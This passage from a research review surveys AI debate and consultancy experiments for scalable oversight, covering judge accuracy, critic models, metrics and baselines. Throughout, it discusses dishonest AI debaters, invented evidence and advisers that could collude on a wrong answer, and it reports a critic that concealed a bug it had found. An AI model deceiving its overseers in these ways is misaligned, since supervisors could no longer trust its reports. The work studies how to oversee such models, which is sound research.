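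Rahman and colleagues also asked judges how confident they were and calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates. After consultancies they scored 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%.

### How much a rise to 57.6% means

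The technical topics are a better test of false beliefs, because judges with the wrong general belief chose the true statement only 20% of the time before the debate. Their accuracy more than doubled after the debate, but most were still wrong.

The experiment split 507 participants across five conditions. The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from 92 people, each of whom judged one debate. Nineteen changed from the wrong statement to the right one, and four changed the other way. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .028). But with 92 judges, the final score of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points, so it isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

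The low starting point also makes the gain look better. If debates only convinced people to ignore their first impression and guess, accuracy would still rise from 41.3% to 50%, which is more than half of the 16-point improvement.

Consultancy did not improve the accuracy of its 80 judges, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Comparing this result with debate's is less reliable than the balanced design suggests. Only 32 of the consultancy judges had the wrong general belief, compared with 45 of the 92 debate judges. Those 32 began with 37.5% accuracy, while the 45 began with 20%, so the debate group had more room to improve. Debate's final nine-point lead is also small enough to arise by chance between groups of this size. The change in the consultancy judges' confidence is more worrying, because it rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100 while their accuracy fell.

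Using judges' confidence can make the answers drawn from them more accurate. In a larger pool that included people from other conditions, judges who reported a confidence of at least 75 after the debate were right 74% of the time. Grouping judges of the same debate in threes afterwards and weighting their votes in proportion to their confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other made them more confident but hardly more accurate.

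Model judges differed because most of them already knew the facts. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 85.3% of the time alone and 78.9% after a debate, a decline that could be due to chance. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The experimenters also instructed models to hold a right or wrong general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate after a debate if its assigned belief was right and less accurate if the belief was wrong. It is hard to say whether this resembles a person defending an opinion or is just a model following its instructions.

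Someone who asked Claude Sonnet 4 and believed its answer would have been right about 85% of the time, far more often than the human judges who read a debate between two copies of a stronger model. Debate is meant to help when we can't assume that the model is honest, and on these questions it protected people from a lying adviser better than consultancy did. But people who read debates were still much less accurate than they would have been with an honest adviser.

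### Checking that the judge found the real flaw

A judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Suppose a critic attacks a flawed proof by objecting to a sound step, and the judge rejects the proof. The experimenter counts this as a success, but training on the verdict would reward the critic for making up an objection.

*FindTheFlaws* was built to detect such cases. It consists of five datasets in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with long solutions that experts marked as correct or flawed. For most of the flawed solutions, the experts also recorded where the error is or what is wrong. An experimenter could have one debater defend a solution and the other attack it, ask the judge which step fails, and compare the answer with the expert's mark. If critics won 80 of 100 debates about flawed solutions but named the marked error in only 50 of those wins, the other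 30 correct verdicts would need a closer look.

Recchia and colleagues tested models on these datasets and found that recognising a flawed solution and finding the flaw are different skills. On the solutions to Diamond questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct from flawed, but worse at identifying the error. Even the best model found the first error in only 69.1% of the flawed solutions. However, what counts as the first error is slightly unclear. When o3 saw the correct and flawed solutions side by side, it agreed with the expert about the first error only 78.5% of the time.

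The marks can also help explain why accuracy falls on harder questions. Judges may be making more random mistakes because they can't follow the arguments, or the debaters may have started to win with false objections, a systematic error that training would reinforce. Researchers can tell these apart by recording which errors the winning critics named, but not from an accuracy score alone.

This method depends on experts who are better than the models at finding errors, and that advantage is disappearing. On the medical solutions, the best model described the error correctly 80.4% of the time, compared with 34.4% for a single clinician. A group of clinicians, like the one that produced the answer key, might have done better. The flaws may also differ from those a deceptive debater would introduce, since experts wrote some of them and edited others that models had produced on request.

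### Facts the judge cannot check

Without a quote checker, a judge who doesn't know the facts can only go by which debater's account seems more plausible. In the debate about supersonic flight, the debater with the true statement pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976 and that the United States had banned civil supersonic flights over its territory in 1973. The opponent claimed that government research had shown reliable supersonic flight to be out of reach, and added that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. Both accounts sounded confident, and a judge would have to remember Concorde to see that the second was false.

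That judge could have found the answer with a short web search, but the experimenters had told participants not to look anything up. Although the topics were unfamiliar, many of the answers were easy to find, so part of the expertise gap came from this rule. GPQA's questions don't have this weakness, because skilled people with web access failed to answer most of them. The answer key for the technical topics is also less certain, because the researchers took the true statements from reliable sources but did not ask specialists to check the pairs.

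Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters sources, which may help. Their judges were right 70.1% of the time after debates, compared with 57.6% for the judges of the technical topics, but the questions, the debaters and the judges' starting points also differed. A citation protects the judge only if somebody confirms that the source exists and supports the claim. Software could do part of this with a fixed library of papers, much as it confirms quotes from a story, but a non-expert still wouldn't know whether a genuine result applies to the patient or the reaction in question. Experimenters also can't assume that judges who are free to search will check claims properly, since the freelancers who searched became more confident in GPT-4's mistakes.

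To find out how much invented evidence matters, an experimenter could ask specialists to mark every false factual claim in the transcripts after the debates. If judges do well only when the liar invented nothing, the method depends on liars not inventing evidence, which nobody can count on. If judges also do well against inventions, the experimenter could use the transcripts to see how honest debaters exposed them, for example by pointing out that an invented result contradicts something the judge already knows.

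### Answers that no expert has

Someone already knew the answer to each of these questions. The reasoning is usually written down too, in a textbook or in the question writer's explanation, and debaters may have learned from it how to explain the subject to people. A system that discovered something new would have to find its own way to explain it, and accuracy on GPQA doesn't measure whether it could.

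Carro and colleagues, in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, used 145 moral and other subjective questions that had no answer key, so they could measure which debater persuaded the judge but not whether the judge was right. They told the debaters about the judge's character, which they had designed to clash with what each model believed. When the models could choose a side, they tended to pick the one the judge would like. In the experiment on technical topics, the debaters knew nothing about the judge's beliefs. A system that had worked with the same supervisor for months would know a lot about that person's beliefs, so the technical experiment would be worth repeating with the judge's first answer shown to both debaters.

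For factual questions, an experimenter could follow Cotra's suggestion to wait for outcomes, and hold debates about, for example, the result of a clinical trial that is still running. Specialists and non-experts would judge the same debates now, and the experimenter would score both groups once the results are out. The answers could not have been in the debaters' training data, and the specialists' only advantage would be their general knowledge of the field. The experiment would be slow, and it would need many questions to show a modest effect because chance would decide some of the outcomes.

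## Mathematics, code and logic in full view of the judge

In experiments on mathematics, code and logic, the judge has all the facts but lacks some of the skill needed to use them. For example, a judge may have a faulty program on the screen and be unable to see the fault. This capability gap is a closer match than a hidden text for the problem of supervising a system that reasons better than people do. These experiments are also a harder test of debate, because a judge who can see everything may do quite well alone.

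### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues made the broadest comparison, running the same protocols on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Judges chose between the right answer and a wrong one, which in most tasks was picked at random.

| What the judge sees | Task | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | QuALITY | Science-fiction stories |
| Question only | BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles |
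| Question only | GPQA with explanation | Graduate-level science; debaters also see an expert's explanation |
| Everything | GPQA | Graduate-level science |
| Everything | MMLU | School and college exams |
| Everything | TruthfulQA | Questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods |
| Everything | GSM8K | School mathematics, with short programs as answers |
| Everything | PrOntoQA | Deductions from a list of stated facts |
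| Everything | MMMU | College-level questions with images |

The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5. They argued for three rounds. For each speech, the model wrote four drafts and kept the one it rated most persuasive. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

Debate beat consultancy with assigned answers on all the tasks. The comparison with direct answering was much less favourable.

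| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering, text hidden | Same comparison, text-only tasks in full view |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges for the tasks in full view. They think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate and that Gemini Pro 1.5 was as strong as the debaters. The gain for GPT-3.5 is doubtful, because if debate made no difference, at least one of four independent comparisons would still reach p < 0.05 about 19% of the time. But the five text-only tasks in full view had 640 questions in total, so a large benefit would probably have shown up. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the only judge on the questions with images, so that task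 had no judge weaker than the debaters and provides little evidence about oversight.

The choice of wrong answers may have reduced the benefit of debate. A random wrong answer is often easy to reject without help, which raises the score for direct answering and leaves less for a debate to add. Khan and colleagues instead used the most tempting wrong answer to each question.

GPQA appears twice so that experimenters can compare the same kind of question with and without a hidden text. The comparison is a good idea, but the hidden text is an expert's explanation of the correct answer. The honest debater can quote it almost line by line, while the dishonest debater has to find support in a text written to show that their answer is wrong. The debaters also learn from the explanation which answer is right, which they may not know otherwise. The two versions therefore differ in what the debaters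 know as well as in what the judge can't see. A fairer version would give the debaters a textbook chapter that doesn't mention the question.

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates in which the strongest judge had picked the wrong side, half of them from PrOntoQA. A PrOntoQA problem might state that Fae is a cat, that every cat is a carnivore and that no carnivore is herbivorous, then ask whether Fae is herbivorous. The two answers are chains of reasoning, and the wrong one has "is" and "is not" swapped. In 11 of the 12 PrOntoQA debates, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Better debaters might have helped the judges in Khan and colleagues' debates, where the honest side had usually missed the best passage, but they would have helped little on PrOntoQA, where the judge often had the correct objection already.

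The TruthfulQA mistakes had more varied causes. In six of the 12, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater picked an interpretation that suited its answer.

Changing the format made little difference. Judges did about as well after one round as after three, and about as well when the debaters gave their first draft as when they gave the best of four. Asking judges to reason step by step before answering had no clear effect or made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges followed their own reasoning and ignored better reasoning from the debaters. They also suggest that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models because they are trained mainly to answer questions directly, and that training them as judges might improve the results.

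Debate also did not help in Khan and colleagues' earlier trials without a hidden text. The same model acted as judge and debaters in those trials, as when Gemini Pro 1.5 judged itself, so they don't show whether debate would have helped a weaker judge.

### When the AI chooses its side

Kenton and colleagues also compared open consultancy with open debate. In both, the AI argues for the answer it prefers, but in open debate an opponent argues for the other answer. The AI's preferred answer was right on 88% of the questions with a text hidden from the judge. On questions the judge could see in full, it was right on 84% of those with only text and 71% of those with images.

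Judges in open consultancy believed the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In open debate they noticed wrong choices much more often but also rejected more right ones. Overall, the strongest judge was about equally accurate under both protocols on the tasks it could see in full, and weaker judges were more accurate in open consultancy.

Some arithmetic shows why an opponent can be useful and still not raise accuracy. Suppose the AI is right 84% of the time. A judge who always agrees is also right 84% of the time. Now suppose an opponent leads the judge to reject half of the wrong choices, but also a tenth of the right ones. The judge's accuracy is

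0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.50 = 0.836,

slightly lower than before. Each percentage point of right choices that the judge now rejects cancels the benefit of catching about five percentage points of wrong ones. If the AI were right 96% of the time, it would cancel 24.

For training, though, the protocols are very different, because a judge who is just as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one gives the AI no reason to prefer right ones. In the example, the judge accepts 90% of right choices after a debate and 50% of wrong ones, so the AI is rewarded more often when it is right. This is the best argument for debate in Kenton and colleagues' results, but the sample is small. If the model was wrong on 16% of 640 questions, only about 100 questions show how judges respond to a sincere mistake. The researchers also reused debates with assigned sides instead of running new ones in which the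 AI chose its side.

Stronger debaters helped less on these tasks than on QuALITY. When Gemini Pro 1.5 judged one-round debates, its accuracy rose with the debaters' strength if a text was hidden from it, but showed no clear trend on tasks in full view. This may be because a judge who can see the whole problem depends less on what the debaters say.

### A critic that may agree

A later set of experiments gave more encouraging results with a less adversarial kind of debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports the original experiments, and *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a post rewritten in June, adds further results. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, writes a solution. Another copy, the critic, reads it and commits to agreeing or disagreeing. Both then speak twice, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is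 right. Both debaters can win if the solution is right and the critic agrees. The main comparison is with a proposer that defends its own solution without a critic.

The experiments used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A programming solution counted as correct if it passed hidden tests. In each puzzle, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. A puzzle solution counted as correct only if it matched the answer in every cell.

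Scores are macro-F1, which stops a judge from doing well by approving everything. F1 for right solutions is

2a / (2a + b + c),

where a is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, b the number of wrong ones it accepts and c the number of right ones it rejects. F1 for wrong solutions has the same form with the roles exchanged, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 60% of solutions are right, a judge who accepts them all has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 0.375.

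The percentages in the table are the shares of problems each model solves alone, and the last two columns give the judge's macro-F1. The Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba and the gpt-oss models from OpenAI. The number in most of their names is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Problems | Debaters | Judge | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 0.692 | 0.833 |
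| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 0.615 | 0.773 |

Debate helped three pairs by 14 to 16 points and had no measurable effect on the other two, though the experiment could have detected a gain of about three to five points. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. The puzzle results are better evidence about supervising a far stronger system because the gap in ability was much larger on the puzzles than on code, although there were fewer puzzles.

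The gain for the larger Qwen pair depends partly on the judge's instructions, which told it to distrust the proposer's defence and look for its own counterexamples. When the researchers removed these and some other rules, the judge's score rose to 0.774 with a consultant and only slightly, to 0.847, after a debate. The gain fell to 7.3 points, so about half of the original gain came from instructions that lowered the judge's score with a consultant. The same change lowered every score for the gpt-oss judge, partly because it more often gave its verdict in an unreadable form.

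The critic's opening statement provided nearly all of the benefit. For the three pairs that improved, removing the later speeches left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. It also roughly halved the cost of judging with the Claude models, from about $184 for 119 puzzles with full debates to about $91 for 120 puzzles with only the critic's opening. A second consultant did not provide the same benefit as the critic. On code, it made no clear difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered the smaller pair's score.

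In an online discussion, a commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments said this "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" and argued that oversight research needs to test adversarial debaters. Elasky and colleagues accept that their debates are not adversarial. A critic who can agree with a right answer never has to invent an objection to it, so the experiments show how a judge uses honest help but provide little evidence about how it resists a debater trying to deceive it.

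### One counterexample, step by step

An example from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* shows how a single test input can settle a dispute about code. The program receives two numbers, n and s. It has to arrange n points in a tree so that the sizes of all the subtrees add up to s, or print "No" if this is impossible. A point's subtree consists of the point itself and everything below it. (The task also limits how many branches the tree may have, which doesn't matter here.)

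1. The proposer's program prints "No" if s is less than n or greater than n(n + 1)/2. Otherwise it builds a tree.
2. The upper limit is right. The largest sum comes from a single chain, with subtrees of sizes n, n − 1 and so on down to 1.
3. The lower limit is wrong. The smallest sum comes from putting every other point directly below the top one. The top point's subtree then has size n and each of the other n − 1 has size 1, which gives 2n − 1.
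4. Take n = 3 and s = 3. The smallest possible sum is 5, so the program should print "No".
5. Because 3 is not less than 3, the program continues. It prints "Yes" and a tree with two points below the top one. The subtrees have sizes 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5.

The judge only has to follow one small case and add three numbers, without understanding the rest of the program. Without a critic, the judge had traced the problem's sample inputs and approved the program. One sample tests the upper limit, but none tests the lower one. After the debate, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3 itself and rejected the program.

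The paper says the critic argued that the lower limit was wrong, but the full transcript shows that the critic had agreed with the proposer. While preparing its first speech, the critic worked out the correct limit and realised that the program might fail, but defended it anyway because its instructions were not to change its position. Its speech assured the judge that the solution was right. The bug was exposed by the critic's earlier reasoning, which it was trying to keep out of its argument but which also appears in the transcript. A real system might not leave such reasoning where the judge can read it.

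In another debate, the critic raised the objection openly, but the judge dismissed it. The program printed 4 instead of 1 for an input of 0. The critic pointed to this input but wrongly said the program would print 0. The gpt-oss judge replied that the program contained a special rule for 0, which it did not, and approved the solution with 99% confidence.

Neither judge could run the code. Running it would have shown that the program printed 4, but to settle the dispute the judge also needed to know that the right answer was 1. The output is easier to judge in the tree problem, because anyone can see that the sum is wrong.

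### When is a critic useful to the judge?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the critic's claims rather than just summarising them. The paper's error rates give the following accuracies.

| Judge | Reading the solution alone | With a consultant | After a debate | Critic's own accuracy |
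|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 78.3% | 80.5% | 87.9% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.8% | 80.8% | 91.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63.0% | 69.7% | 80.7% | 78.1% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 83.3% | 81.9% | 83.1% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.9% | 76.4% | 77.6% | 76.4% |

The critic was 11 to 15 points more accurate than the unaided judge in the three pairs that improved. In the other two it was barely better or slightly worse. To find out whether judges checked the critic's claims, the researchers had Claude Opus classify the reasoning behind correct verdicts, though no person checked its classifications. The judges that benefited from debate nearly always did some checking of their own. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of correct verdicts after a consultancy but only 31% after a debate.

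The experiment can't separate the two parts of the condition, because both held in three of the five pairs and both failed in the other two. The critic's accuracy may be the only part that matters. In the three pairs that improved, the judge's accuracy after a debate was within three points of the critic's, so a judge who copied the critic's opinion would have done about as well. The larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall (the share of cases it labelled correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues conclude that judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's view, although the judges' instructions were to verify the solution themselves.

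The difference in recall isn't proof, since problems that defeat a critic are likely to be harder for the judge too. An experimenter could find out whether the judge checks the critic's arguments or copies its conclusions by having the critic argue against its real opinion on a random half of the problems. A judge who checks would often notice, while one who copies would be wrong about as often as the reversed critic.

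The rewritten post puts more emphasis on the judge's ability, saying that debate helps once the judge is above some threshold that differs between subjects. The results on code fit this, because the only judge that benefited was the best at solving the problems alone. But a judge can be too strong to need help. When the researchers replaced the larger Qwen pair's judge with a copy of the debaters' own model, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14 points to 3.3, and to a statistically insignificant 1.9 with the simpler instructions. The judge's score after a debate hardly changed, and the advantage shrank because the new judge was much better at evaluating solutions with only a consultant.

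Debate seems to help most when the judge is strong enough to use an objection but too weak to find it. An experimenter can easily check this before running any debates by having the critic and the judge separately assess the same hundred or so solutions. If the judge does as well as the critic, a debate can add little.

### Mathematics, and answer keys that miss the point

The mathematics results in the June post come from competition problems with a single final answer. Elasky and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy for two of three pairs. The table also shows the judge's macro-F1 when the judge reads only the proposed solution.

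| Debaters and judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

In every pair, the consultant made the judge worse by persuading it to accept wrong answers. Compared with a judge who reads only the solution, debate helped the larger Qwen pair by five points, made no difference to gpt-oss and hurt the smallest judge. Most of debate's apparent advantage in mathematics therefore comes from the consultant misleading the judge. The "solution alone" condition takes little compute, and the comparison would have been misleading without it.

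Grading by the final answer can also reward a critic for accepting an incomplete proof. In one trial, the proposer had to find the largest possible value of a ratio. It claimed without proof that a particular sequence was the best choice, and the critic accepted this. The final number was right, so the critic's approval counted as correct. If the critic had objected to the missing proof and the judge had rejected the solution, both would have been marked wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives this problem as a reason for leaving mathematics out of the main experiments.

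Code has a similar problem when the hidden tests don't match the instructions. The researchers first tried BigCodeBench, a widely used collection of 1,140 Python tasks, and found that judges approved failing programs 90% of the time after a debate, compared with 30% when they read the solution alone. They traced much of this to the tests. One task was to produce a series covering every day in a range, including both end dates. From 1 to 10 January that is ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten, and the judge approved them, but they failed the test. An automated review flagged at least one problem in 57% of the tasks.

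Faulty tests are especially harmful in debate because they can reward a critic for attacking good work. A critic that knows the tests are faulty can truthfully predict that a correct program will fail them. Before using a set of coding problems, experimenters should have someone examine the cases where two strong models agree with each other but disagree with the tests.

### Letting the advisers settle it

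If weak judges can't follow an argument between experts, it might be better for the experts to resolve the disagreement themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested this on 620 multiple-choice questions from GPQA and two other collections of expert-level questions. On each question, two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In debate, each model had to defend its first answer. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the point on which their arguments really differed, and each could adopt the other's answer. The judge then read the discussion and chose an answer.

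Two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, averaged 62.1% after disagreement resolution, 57.0% with two consultants who never replied to each other, and 49.2% after debate. One of the two proposed answers was always right, so picking between them at random would have scored 50%, and debate did not help these judges do better than that.

The advantage depended on the judge. For one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers also used GPT-4 as a judge and compared judges by how well they did alone. Disagreement resolution was 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judges but about three points worse for the stronger ones. A short calculation explains the reversal. Suppose the advisers agree on the right answer in a share t of cases, agree on the wrong one in a share w, and otherwise still disagree. Let q be the judge's chance of picking the right side of a disagreement.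 If the judge accepts every agreement, disagreement resolution gives an accuracy of

t + q(1 − t − w),

while debate gives q. Disagreement resolution is therefore better when t/(t + w) is greater than q. In words, it wins if the advisers' agreements are right more often than the judge's verdicts on debates. At about 62% for the advisers and 49% for the weak judges it wins easily, but it would lose to debate with a judge who picked the right side 70% of the time.

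The judges did very little overseeing in this protocol. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer more than 99% of the time. On average, the better adviser in each pair had been right on 64.6% of these questions before any discussion, so always believing that adviser would have worked slightly better. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisers are honest, but two advisers who wanted to deceive the judge could do so just by agreeing on a wrong answer.

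### The test that Dan Valentine set

Dan Valentine, a co-author of Khan and colleagues' paper, proposed testing whether debates between next-generation models help GPT-4 on tasks where those models are much better. None of these experiments is exactly that test. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge newer models, but their analysis by judge strength compares debate with disagreement resolution, not with GPT-4's own answers.

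The puzzle experiments come closest to the success that Valentine hoped for. Gemini 3.1 Pro solves five times as many puzzles as Gemini 3 Flash, and debate raised the weaker model's accuracy in judging solutions from 76% to 92%. However, the critic was free to agree, and no debater was assigned a wrong answer to defend. When Kenton and colleagues assigned sides, weaker judges gained little or nothing, but the debaters were models from 2024 and may not have been far enough ahead of the judges. The adversarial version of the test still has to be run with current models, assigned sides, tempting wrong answers, and a judge that can solve only a small share of the problems alone.

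### From a test input to a research plan

A test input can settle a dispute about code because anyone can check in seconds what the program does with it. Similarly, a proposed rule in the puzzles has to fit every example pair, so a false objection is hard to sustain. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, critics wrongly objected to correct solutions in 0.8% to 1.7% of puzzle debates and in 3.0% to 10.7% of code debates. The researchers think a false account of what a program does is easier to make plausible, at least to a judge who isn't running it. Different models worked on the two kinds of problem, which may explain part of the difference.

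A judge can check less of a research plan in this way. Suppose an AI proposes a two-year study of whether a drug slows memory loss. If a critic objects that the sample is too small for the expected effect, or that the plan measures memory in one section and reaction time in another, the judge can confirm it. But the critic might also object that the drug won't reach the right part of the brain, or that another approach would be more promising. The judge can't run the study to find out, and a false objection of this sort may sound as convincing as a true one. Success on code supports using debate for the first kind of objection, but it provides very little evidence about the second, which often decides whether a plan is worth pursuing.

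A further limit is that in every pair, the proposer and the critic were copies of the same model, and the judge came from the same developer, so they may share blind spots. Shared blind spots could help explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro approved about 22% of the wrong solutions that its own copy had proposed, and Claude Opus 4.6 about half. The reviews suggest that critics usually made this mistake by checking the solution against the proposer's rule without checking whether the rule fitted the examples. A critic required to object every time would have to look for a fault, but it would also attack every right solution.

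A commenter on the post suggested using critics from a different family of models, which might notice different errors, and Elasky and colleagues said they would try it. Jiang and colleagues paired models from different developers but kept only questions on which the two disagreed, so their results leave out every case in which both made the same mistake. Measuring blind spots requires keeping those cases and reporting how many wrong solutions no critic challenged.

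The dependence on runnable checks would also be easy to measure by giving the same code problems to three groups of judges. One group would see the debate and could run the program on any input, one would see the debate but could only read the program, and one could run the program but would not see the debate. If judges who can run code do just as well without the debate, their accuracy comes from running the code. If debate helps them because the critic knows which input to try, the result would resemble a real workplace, where a supervisor has the tools to check any claim but not the time to check them all.

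## Choosing the baseline, the score and the size of the gap

The same verdicts can make debate look like a success or a failure, depending on the baseline. In the hidden-story experiment by Khan and colleagues, the model judge was right 48% of the time alone, 54% with a consultant, 75.6% after a debate and 92.5% when it could read the story. Compared with the judge alone, debate added 27.6 points. But the debaters were copies of the same model and had read the story, so a judge who asked one of them for its own answer and believed it would have been right about 92.5% of the time, more often than after a debate.

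### Performance gap recovered

Performance gap recovered is the share of the distance between the unaided judge and the fully informed judge that a protocol closes. If the unaided judge's accuracy is u, the informed judge's is f and the judge's accuracy under the protocol is a, it equals

(a − u) / (f − u).

A value of 0% means the protocol didn't help the judge, and 100% means it helped as much as the missing material would have. For the model judge, debate recovers 27.6/44.5, or 62%, and consultancy recovers 6/44.5, or about 13%.

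The measure accounts for how much room a judge had to improve. If the informed judge scores 95%, a ten-point gain from 50% to 60% recovers 22% of the gap, while a ten-point gain from 80% to 90% recovers 67%.

The share of the gap that debate recovers depends heavily on the ceiling, which experimenters often have to estimate. Khan and colleagues' human judges were right 60% of the time alone and 88% after a debate. No one tested them with the story, so the ceiling of 89% comes from the readers who checked the HARD questions in QuALITY. With that ceiling, debate recovers 28/29 of the gap, or 97%. But Khan and colleagues expect informed judges to do better than 89% on their questions, because they kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. With a ceiling of 100%, debate recovers 28/40, or 70%, which is also the share of the unaided judges' mistakes that it removed.

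A sampling error of five points in the model judge's accuracy after a debate would also change the share of the gap recovered by 11 points, and the effect grows as the gap shrinks. If the unaided judge scores 85% and the informed judge 88%, a one-point error changes the result by 33 points, which makes the measure useless.

When nothing is hidden from the judge, there is no informed judge whose accuracy can serve as the ceiling. The debaters' own accuracy is a natural substitute, but a judge can exceed it. In the puzzle experiment in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy as a judge rose from 75.8% when it read only the solution to 91.7% after a debate, while the critic's accuracy was 90.9%. Debate therefore recovered 105% of the gap when the critic's accuracy is used as the ceiling.

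### An adviser who has to lie half the time

Ordinary consultancy is easy to beat because the adviser's answer is assigned at random, so a judge who always believes the adviser gets only 50% of questions right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that beating this baseline amounts to showing that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. That result is useful, but a developer can't use it to determine which protocol is best.

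In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed letting the consultant choose which answer to argue for, as a way of training an expert consultant that may be trying to deceive its supervisor. The consultant picks an answer and justifies it, a non-expert estimates how likely that answer is to be right, and the estimate is the consultant's reward. After training, the user takes whichever answer the consultant picks. Kenton and colleagues used the same name for a slightly different method. They didn't train the consultant, and they scored the judge's verdict rather than the consultant's choice. Published figures for open consultancy can therefore measure either the consultant's accuracy or the judge's, so it helps to check which before comparing them.

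Roger's method works on any question where the best case for the truth is more convincing than the best case for the lie, because an expert trained to be convincing will then argue for the truth even if it would otherwise argue for the lie. If this holds for 90% of questions, the trained expert gives the right answer to 90% of them. The judge has a harder job when the expert is assigned a side, because it sees only one case and must decide whether that case is as convincing as a true one would be.

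Roger uses simplified examples to show that open consultancy could even beat debate. In one, judges are very noisy. Suppose true arguments are on average more convincing than false ones by 0.2 standard deviations, and the noise in each argument's effect is independent of the other's. The true argument comes out ahead in only 56% of debates. But an expert that can't predict the noise does best by always arguing for the truth, so open consultancy is right every time. Another involves a long calculation whose result nobody can guess in advance. An open consultant can finish the calculation before choosing an answer. A debater with an assigned side has less reason to, because half the time the result will help its opponent.

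Roger called some of these assumptions unrealistic, and Akbir Khan, first author of the hidden-story experiment, made the more basic objection that how convincing an argument is depends on the protocol. Khan said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either one alone. In a debate, the judge sees both and has to choose. The truth may therefore not be more convincing when the judge hears only one side. If it isn't, an open consultant that wants to deceive can pick the wrong answer every time, whereas random assignment at least prevents it from choosing when to lie. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better with very capable AIs, but he thought that experiments would have to show when and for which tasks.

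Khan and colleagues' results provide a little evidence on this point. The judge was 54% accurate in consultancy, which means the consultant convinced it 8 percentage points more often when arguing for the right answer. The truth was slightly more convincing on average, but the average doesn't show how often the lie was more convincing. An experimenter could find out by comparing the two consultancies on each question. Roger put the chance that a trained open consultant would beat debate at 70% on QuALITY and 50% on GPQA.

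A researcher who had used assigned consultancy defended it to Roger as a research tool. If an adviser is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it, without supervising anything. Starting every protocol from an even chance makes it easier to see how much the judge learns from each. The researcher also argued that open consultancy should be compared with a form of debate in which the AI chooses its answer, since a model trained through debate would do the same. Roger accepted that assigned consultancy could help researchers improve a debate protocol, but argued that debate has to beat the best alternative if the question is how best to use an untrusted expert, and that assigned consultancy is unlikely to be the best alternative.

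### What should the judge do alone?

When the judge can't see the text, its unaided accuracy is close to 50% almost by design, so a higher score with debate shows only that some useful information got through. The unaided judge is harder to beat when it can see everything, as the small or missing gains in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues suggest. The debaters then have to point out something the judge would have missed.

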